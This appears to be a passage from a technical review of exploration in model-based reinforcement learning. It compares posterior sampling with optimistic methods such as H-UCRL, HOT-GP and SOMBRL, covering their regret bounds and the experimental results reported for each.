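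In a small version of RiverSwim, where the agent must swim against a current to reach a large reward, the agent failed with GPT-4o but matched ordinary posterior sampling with o1-mini. On a longer river, it failed with o1-mini too, because the model planned badly under random transitions. Both language models are now old, and o1-mini's better result suggests that newer ones would improve further. In another experiment, the agent had to solve customers' problems. The language model wrote the prior itself and sometimes left out the true cause, which a better sampler would not fix. Performance improved greatly when the researchers made sure that the prior included the true cause.

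*Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) presents the design as a template that gives up statistical rigour for tractability. *Prompt Driven Exploration* (2026) departs further from posterior sampling. Its agent chooses a behaviour by sampling a text prompt for a robot's policy to follow, and a vision-language model revises the set of prompts based on the results. Sampling a prompt resembles sampling a policy in posterior sampling, but the agent has no dynamics model from which to derive the policy.

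### Sampling models without exploring

Researchers have also applied posterior sampling to offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed dataset. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) introduces PSPO, which trains a policy on transitions simulated by an ensemble of dynamics models. Each model's weight is proportional to exp(−βF), where F measures how much its predictions disagree with the agent's current value estimates. If β = 5 and two models have F = 0.1 and F = 0.3, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. Most offline methods instead penalise the policy for going where the models are uncertain. On standard benchmarks, PSPO did better than earlier methods without such a penalty.

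Lin and colleagues call PSPO a variant of Thompson sampling, but it does not explore the environment. When an ordinary Thompson sampling agent samples a model that wrongly predicts high rewards in an unvisited region, it goes there and collects data that correct the model. PSPO uses the sampled model only to generate simulated data, so no new data can correct the error before the policy is deployed. The weights cannot reliably correct it either, because they favor agreement with value estimates learned partly from the same models. PSPO limits the damage by keeping the policy close to a reference policy. Its main objective also uses a newly sampled model at every simulated step, so even in simulation the agent does not follow one model for a whole episode.

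## Posterior sampling against optimistic exploration

An ensemble of five networks approximates a posterior poorly when the agent must sample one network and rely on it for a whole episode. An optimistic agent needs only an interval around each prediction, so it depends less on the quality of that approximation. The main theoretical argument for sampling is that optimism explores inefficiently when episodes are long. However, optimism did better in the best-known experiment with learned dynamics, though the experiment only partly explained why.

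### Assuming the best at every step

Optimistic agents usually compute a separate confidence interval for each state-action pair and plan as though the top of every interval were correct. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, and the agent's reward estimate at each step has an independent error with standard deviation 1. An agent that is one standard deviation optimistic at every step adds 100 to the predicted return. But independent errors partly cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation of only √100 = 10, and a posterior draw typically differs from the average prediction by about 10.

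*On Optimistic versus Randomized Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (Osband and Van Roy, 2017) shows how adding optimism separately at each step can distort a decision. The agent chooses between a high road with a known total reward of 1 and a low road with τ steps of uncertain reward. The low road's total reward has mean 0. Its standard deviation is ε for any τ, because the steps are independent and each has standard deviation ε/√τ. An optimistic agent that adds c standard deviations at every step adds cε√τ in total, when cε would be enough.

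With ε = 0.2, c = 2 and τ = 100, the optimistic agent adds 4 and takes the low road, even though the total would have to be five standard deviations above its mean to exceed 1. If the low road is really worth 0 and each observed reward has noise of standard deviation 0.1, the agent takes it about 375 times, losing 1 each time, before its intervals are narrow enough for it to switch to the high road. A posterior sampling agent takes the low road about once in 3.5 million episodes. With τ = 4, the optimistic agent would add only 0.8 and take the high road immediately, although its uncertainty about the total is the same.

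Reducing c to 0.2 solves the problem for τ = 100 but creates the opposite problem on short roads. With τ = 1 and ε = 2, the agent adds a bonus of only 0.4 and never tries the low road, which has a 31% chance of being the better choice. Osband and Van Roy describe a similar error for branching. If an action leads to one of 25 equally likely states whose values are independent, each with a standard deviation of 5, the average value has a standard deviation of 1, but averaging the optimistic bonuses gives 5c.

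They also report that posterior sampling learned much faster than UCRL2, a standard optimistic algorithm for tabular problems, on a version of RiverSwim. They concede that an optimistic agent could in principle combine its uncertainties correctly and do at least as well, though the computation may be intractable. The advantage also doesn't appear in every problem. On a chain of N states in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017), both approaches need a number of episodes proportional to N, while pure exploitation needs about 2ᴺ.

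The argument is strongest when errors are independent, as in a table with independent rows. A smooth dynamics function makes them dependent. If one unknown offset caused all 100 errors in the first example, their sum would have a standard deviation of 100, and a posterior draw would typically deviate by as much as the optimistic agent assumes. If each offset lasted ten steps and the ten offsets were independent, the standard deviation would be about 32. With learned dynamics, how much optimism overshoots therefore depends on how long errors persist along a trajectory.

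### Model error as an extra control

Optimism also requires a harder calculation. The agent must search for the best policy and the most favourable model at the same time:

π = argmax over π of max over f in 𝓜 of J(f, π),

where 𝓜 is the set of models that are compatible with the data. Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2020), in *Information Theoretic Regret Bounds for Online Nonlinear Control*, note that this problem is NP-hard in general, so probably no algorithm can solve every case efficiently. Their theory assumes that some procedure solves it anyway. A posterior sampling agent avoids the joint search because it has already fixed f when it starts to plan.

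Curi and colleagues found a way to make the joint search practical, which they call hallucinated upper-confidence reinforcement learning (H-UCRL). They write every plausible model as

f(s, a) = μ(s, a) + β Σ(s, a) η(s, a), with each coordinate of η between −1 and 1.

Here μ is the model's average prediction, Σ is the diagonal matrix of epistemic standard deviations for each state coordinate, and β sets the width of the interval. Choosing a model now means choosing η. When the policy is fixed, the action depends only on the state, so η can depend on the state alone. The planner can then treat η as a second set of controls that it can use without penalty.

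For example, suppose the model predicts that a motor command of 0.9 sends a toy car 50 centimetres, with a standard deviation of 10, and β = 2. The planner can choose any distance from 30 to 70 centimetres by setting η between −1 and 1. If the reward is at 70 centimetres, the planner sets η = 1. The agent then discards η, carries out the real command and records where the car stops.

This turns optimistic planning into ordinary planning with more controls, so existing planners can handle it. A task with 17 state coordinates and 6 action coordinates needs 23 controls, one for each coordinate. Curi and colleagues' agent trains a policy for both kinds of control between episodes, then uses it to start a short search at every real step.

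H-UCRL requires only calibrated one-step predictions and doesn't sample functions. Calibration means that, with high probability, the true f lies within β standard deviations of μ at every state and action. Neural networks often don't meet this condition, but designers can check one-step intervals against recorded transitions and widen them if necessary. Checking whether a sampled function is plausible over a whole trajectory is harder.

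The set 𝓜 also includes models the agent has ruled out. In the corridor with unknown controls, each press of A has an average effect of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With β = 1, the planner can set η = 1 at every step and plan to move right whichever button it presses. Its plan might alternate between A and B as though both moved the agent right, which the agent knows to be impossible. In the real corridor, that plan would bring the agent back to the middle, although the agent would learn the controls on the way.

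#### A bound that is exponential in the horizon

Curi and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the regret of H-UCRL over K episodes is at most of order

Lᴴ βᴴ √(H³ K I).

L limits how quickly the model's standard deviation can change between nearby inputs. I is the largest total of squared standard deviations that the agent could encounter in K episodes. For Gaussian processes with common kernels, the bound grows more slowly than K. It limits worst-case regret, unlike a Bayesian bound.

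The drawback of the bound is its factor Lᴴβᴴ. The real and optimistic trajectories start together and then separate, but the agent's data reduce its uncertainty only along the real one, so the proof has to allow the gap to grow by a constant factor at every step. With L = 1 and β = 2, Lᴴβᴴ is about a million for H = 20. For the 400-step episodes in Curi and colleagues' pendulum experiment, it would be about 10¹²⁰, which makes the guarantee useless. A different optimistic algorithm could avoid the exponential factor if the agent knew in advance how quickly the true dynamics can change, but nobody can implement that algorithm.

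Kakade and colleagues' bound shows that optimism does not require such a factor. If f is linear in d known features, the noise is Gaussian, the cost of each step lies between 0 and 1, and d + d_s is at least H, their optimistic agent has an expected regret of Õ(√(d(d + d_s)H³K)). With 100 features, 10 state coordinates and H = 20, this bound falls below the largest possible regret after about 220,000 episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms. The proof relies heavily on the noise, as do the proofs for posterior sampling. Kakade and colleagues also conjectured that their techniques would give a Bayesian bound for Thompson sampling, and Flynn and colleagues have since proved one for Gaussian process priors.

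### Experiments with action penalties

Curi and colleagues compared H-UCRL with greedy exploitation and Thompson sampling on simulated control tasks. All three agents used ensembles of five networks that predict both a mean and a variance, and each result is an average over five random seeds. The Thompson sampling agent used ensemble sampling, with one network per episode. The reward was a state reward minus ρ times a penalty for large actions.

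The penalty ρ makes exploration harder because it favors doing nothing. In the pendulum task, the agent has to swing a hanging pendulum upright, and it earns a state reward only near the top. An agent that never moves earns zero, and moving a little adds a penalty without earning any state reward, so small random changes to a policy of staying still always lower the return.

Without a penalty, the greedy, Thompson sampling and H-UCRL agents all learned the swing-up. With a penalty of ρ = 0.1, the greedy agent found it only in some runs, and with ρ = 0.2, only H-UCRL succeeded. On a cart-pole with ρ = 0.2, H-UCRL found the swing-up after the fifth episode, while Thompson sampling found it in one run, after the thirty-fifth episode.

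H-UCRL's advantage depended on the reward. In two tasks, a seven-joint robot arm reaches for a target or pushes an object, and the reward rises steadily as the arm or object gets closer to its goal. All three agents did equally well on these tasks over 50 episodes, whatever the penalty. When Curi and colleagues changed the reaching task to reward the arm only near the target, H-UCRL did better, especially with larger penalties.

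On the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, H-UCRL learned faster than the other two agents over 250 episodes at every penalty, including zero. The other two settled on poor gaits when the penalty was large. The half-cheetah's reward for speed is not sparse, so hard dynamics alone can apparently make exploration worthwhile.

### Why the sampling agent failed

Curi and colleagues had not expected Thompson sampling to do so badly, and they tested six possible causes on the pendulum. The table shows the first five.

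| Possible cause | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The policy exploits errors in the sampled network | Compare simulated and real returns | Simulated returns were low too |
| The networks agree too much | Measure their disagreement along simulated trajectories | At least as large as for H-UCRL |
| Five networks are too few | Use up to 100 networks | With ρ = 0.1, ensembles of 20, 50 and 100 each succeeded in one run of five; with ρ = 0.2, none did |
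| Resampling the data makes the networks inconsistent | Train every network on all the data | Almost no change |
| An ensemble is the wrong kind of posterior | Use 1,296 random or 625 quadrature Fourier features | Sampling failed with any penalty above zero; optimism with the same features succeeded |

The last row is the most informative, because sampling failed with three quite different approximate posteriors while optimism succeeded with the same ones. With random features and no penalty, however, the optimistic agent did worse than the other two, perhaps because of variance starvation. The quadrature features did not cause this problem.

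In the sixth test, Curi and colleagues collected data with H-UCRL and saved its five networks after the first, fifth and tenth episodes. They optimised a separate policy for each network and recorded the best simulated return of the five. After one episode, the optimistic planner always found a swing-up in simulation, but the best single-network policy had a return of zero. With ρ = 0.1, optimising against a single network found a swing-up after ten episodes but not after five. With ρ = 0.2, it found none within ten.

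Curi and colleagues concluded that five networks are enough to build one-step intervals but too few to represent the variety of possible trajectories. Different networks may be optimistic in different regions, and H-UCRL can use the favourable prediction in each, whereas a Thompson sampling agent has to use one network's predictions everywhere. They estimate that if B networks provide enough variety for one step, H steps would need Bᴴ networks.

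Suppose a successful swing-up requires favourable predictions in ten separate regions, and each network predicts favourably in each region with probability 1/2, independently. With five networks, the chance that at least one predicts favourably in all ten regions is about 0.5%, while the chance that every region has at least one network that predicts favourably is about 73%.

#### A poor rule or a poor posterior

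The ten-region example also casts some doubt on the diagnosis. If the agent's beliefs about the regions are independent, an exact posterior draw is favourable in all ten with probability 1/1,024. By probability matching, an exact agent would attempt the swing-up about once in a thousand episodes, and a richer ensemble would not make it faster. H-UCRL succeeds by assuming the best in every region at once. The same assumption makes optimism wasteful on Osband and Van Roy's low road, but it works on the pendulum because a swing-up is possible.

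Curi and colleagues' experiments therefore cannot separate four explanations:

- The posterior sampling rule may be too cautious for tasks that need a long run of favourable outcomes, even with exact draws.
- The approximate posteriors may have too little variety along whole trajectories, as Curi and colleagues believe.
- The prior may give too little probability to dynamics like those of the pendulum. Curi and colleagues did not tune the settings of the Gaussian process kernel.
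- The planner may fail to find a swing-up that the sampled model allows. The extra controls in H-UCRL let the planner push the simulated state towards the reward directly, which may make the search easier as well as more optimistic.

The sixth test does not rule out the last explanation. It shows that the optimiser could find a swing-up in a single network at ρ = 0.1 once the data were good, but it does not show whether the optimiser missed any at ρ = 0.2.

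Exact posterior draws would help separate the effect of the exploration rule from that of the approximate posterior. Curi and colleagues left out Thompson sampling with an exact Gaussian process because of the computation it requires. But the pendulum has only two state dimensions and one action dimension, so pathwise conditioning could now provide nearly exact draws. Drawing the true dynamics from the agent's own prior would also rule out the third explanation.

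### Thompson sampling in the place of optimism

Curi and colleagues cite Kakade and colleagues' paper as further evidence that approximate Thompson sampling fails without strong prior knowledge, but the paper's experiments are more favourable to sampling than that suggests. Kakade and colleagues analysed an optimistic algorithm, LC³, but did not implement it because of the joint search. Instead, they drew the weights of a linear model from a Gaussian, whose covariance they scaled by a constant tuned for each task, and planned with the draw.

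The table shows the scores after 200,000 steps, averaged over four seeds, with 200 random Fourier features on most tasks. The last column gives the same planner's score when it has the true dynamics.

| Task | Tuned constant | Sampling agent | PETS | Planner with the true model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 0 | 0.0 | −20.5 | 0.0 |
| Acrobot | 10⁻³ | 95.4 | 12.5 | 177.8 |
| Cart-pole | 10⁻⁴ | 199.7 | 199.5 | 199.8 |
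| Mountain car | 10⁻⁶ | 27.3 | −57.9 | 24.9 |
| Reacher | 0 | −4.1 | −12.3 | −2.4 |
| Hopper | 10⁻² | −1,016.5 | 1,125.0 | 2,995.7 |

The agent ranked first or second among 11 algorithms on the first five tasks and seventh on the hopper. In two of its three first places the constant was 0, which means the agent acted greedily and did not sample. The other constants are small, but this doesn't prove that an exact posterior would have been too wide. The posterior covariance of a linear model includes the noise variance σ² as a factor, and the covariance that the constant scales does not. The constant partly takes the place of σ², which is small or zero in these simulators.

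A maze experiment gives clearer evidence that sampling helped. The agent had 50 episodes of 30 steps to find a goal. Its reward rose as its straight-line distance to the goal shrank, so a greedy agent could get stuck behind a wall. Its model had one feature for each of the 100 combinations of cell and move, so it was essentially a table. With the best constant, 10⁻³, the agent always reached the goal within the 50 episodes, first reaching it after 25 on average. PETS and a random walk never reached it.

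The failure on the hopper appears to come from the model's features. Kakade and colleagues found that adding more random features barely reduced the model's error on some tasks with contact. An optimistic agent with the same features would have the same inaccurate model.

In their last experiment, a simulated arm and hand with 33 degrees of freedom had to pick up a ball whose mass, balance and contact properties were unknown. The agent's features were now the predictions of six physics simulators, each with different random properties for the ball. It succeeded within ten attempts. The agent made no progress with random features and little with features from a neural network trained on 30 good trajectories. Planning with any single simulator also failed. Prior knowledge therefore made the difference here, but the experiment did not include an optimistic agent, so it does not show whether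 posterior sampling or optimism needs such knowledge more.

### Optimistic Thompson sampling

HOT-GP, a later method by Bayrooti and colleagues (2024), combines the two approaches through optimistic Thompson sampling. They argue that an agent should be optimistic about a state only to the extent that the state is linked to reward. HOT-GP learns the reward function, which H-UCRL assumes is known. It uses a single Gaussian process, with a neural network as its mean function, to model the next state and the reward together, including the correlations between them.

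To simulate a transition, the agent takes two steps:

1. Draw a reward from the predicted distribution, but only from the part above a chosen percentile.
2. Take the next state that the model expects, given that reward.

Suppose the standard deviation is 1 for the reward and 2 for the next position, and their correlation is 0.5. If the agent draws a reward one standard deviation above the mean, it expects a position 0.5 × 2 = 1 unit further along. If the correlation were 0, the high reward would not change the predicted position. The agent draws rewards only from above a set percentile, which starts at 10% because early reward estimates are unreliable and rises to 30%, 50% or 70% during training. At 50%, the average draw is 0.8 standard deviations above the mean.

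On the half-cheetah, the agent with the mildest setting took 250,000 steps to match the final score that SAC, the model-free baseline, reached in 3 million. On a reaching task with rare rewards, it matched SAC's best score in a small fraction of SAC's million steps at each of the penalties 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. It also learned that task much faster than both MBPO and an optimistic version of MBPO that ignored the link between state and reward. In a simple maze, it did no better than a greedy agent. In a larger maze with several dead ends, the greedy agent failed to learn useful behaviour and the most optimistic setting did best.

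These results support modelling the reward and the state together, as does an ablation on a robot coverage task, where removing the correlation hurt performance. The results are weaker evidence about posterior sampling. The comparison agent that Bayrooti and colleagues call Thompson sampling also draws an optimistic reward, then draws the next state at random instead of taking its expected value. It makes a new draw for every simulated transition, so it never follows one sampled function for an episode. Neither does HOT-GP, which trains its policy on single simulated steps from recorded states because simulating five steps in a row made learning worse.

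The comparison with H-UCRL on the coverage task, in which a robot must visit valuable cells, is also weak. HOT-GP learned the task within 200,000 steps and H-UCRL did not, even when given the true reward. But this version of H-UCRL tried five random values of η at each simulated step and kept the one with the highest immediate reward, instead of planning η over the whole episode. It also used β = 0.01, so its optimism could move a prediction by at most a hundredth of a standard deviation. Bayrooti and colleagues suggest that H-UCRL may have targeted states the robot could not reach, but that is unlikely with changes this small.

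### Uncertainty as a reward

More recent work has mostly moved towards simpler forms of optimism. Sukhija and colleagues' method, SOMBRL, avoids both the function draw and the extra controls. The agent plans with the average dynamics μ and adds a bonus for uncertainty to the reward:

π = argmax over π of E[ Σₕ ( r(sₕ, aₕ) + λ‖σ(sₕ, aₕ)‖ ) ], with sₕ₊₁ = μ(sₕ, aₕ) + ωₕ.

In the one-step example where the greedy agent got stuck, the action it had tried once had a posterior mean of 0.45 and a standard deviation of 0.3, while a distant action had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With λ = 1, their scores are 0.75 and 1, so the agent tries the distant action. With λ = 0, the agent is greedy, and with a very large λ, it ignores the task and only explores.

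If λ is large enough, the bonus makes the agent optimistic, meaning that the planned return of every policy is at least its true return. A policy's return under μ differs from its true return because of one-step prediction errors. Each error is at most a multiple of σ, so the bonuses along the path can outweigh the total error. Sukhija and colleagues prove that a λ of order √Γ is enough, where Γ is the maximum information gain, and that regret is then at most of order Γ^(3/2)·√K. This bound is a factor of √Γ worse than Kakade and colleagues', but the agent can carry out the planning step. For more general noise, Sukhija and colleagues' bound removes a factor exponential in the horizon from H-UCRL's bound.

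The bonus adds up standard deviations along the path, so Osband and Van Roy's objection applies to it in full. In practice the agent adjusts λ automatically during training instead of using the theoretical value. This limits the wasted exploration, but the bonus still sums standard deviations.

With Gaussian process models on a pendulum and a mountain car, SOMBRL scored higher than H-UCRL, which took about three times as much computation. Sukhija and colleagues attribute H-UCRL's lower scores to the difficulty of the joint search. H-UCRL becomes less practical relative to SOMBRL as the number of state coordinates grows. On their largest task, a simulated humanoid with 67 state and 21 action coordinates, H-UCRL would need 88 controls, while SOMBRL needs 21.

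They also added the bonus to three existing agents. With the bonus, MBPO solved tasks with rare rewards on which the greedy versions failed. The bonus made little difference on most tasks for Dreamer, which learns from images, but in the Atari game Venture, Dreamer scored only with the bonus. When actions were penalized, ordinary Dreamer failed to solve a cart-pole task and a finger-spinning task, and the bonus raised its returns considerably. None of these main experiments includes a Thompson sampling agent, although the MBPO version already trained an ensemble and could have picked one network from it per episode.

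Sukhija and colleagues rewarded a radio-controlled car only when it was close to the parking position. The agent with the bonus learned to park. Without the bonus, the same agent learned to park in one of five attempts, and in the other four it learned to stay at the starting position.
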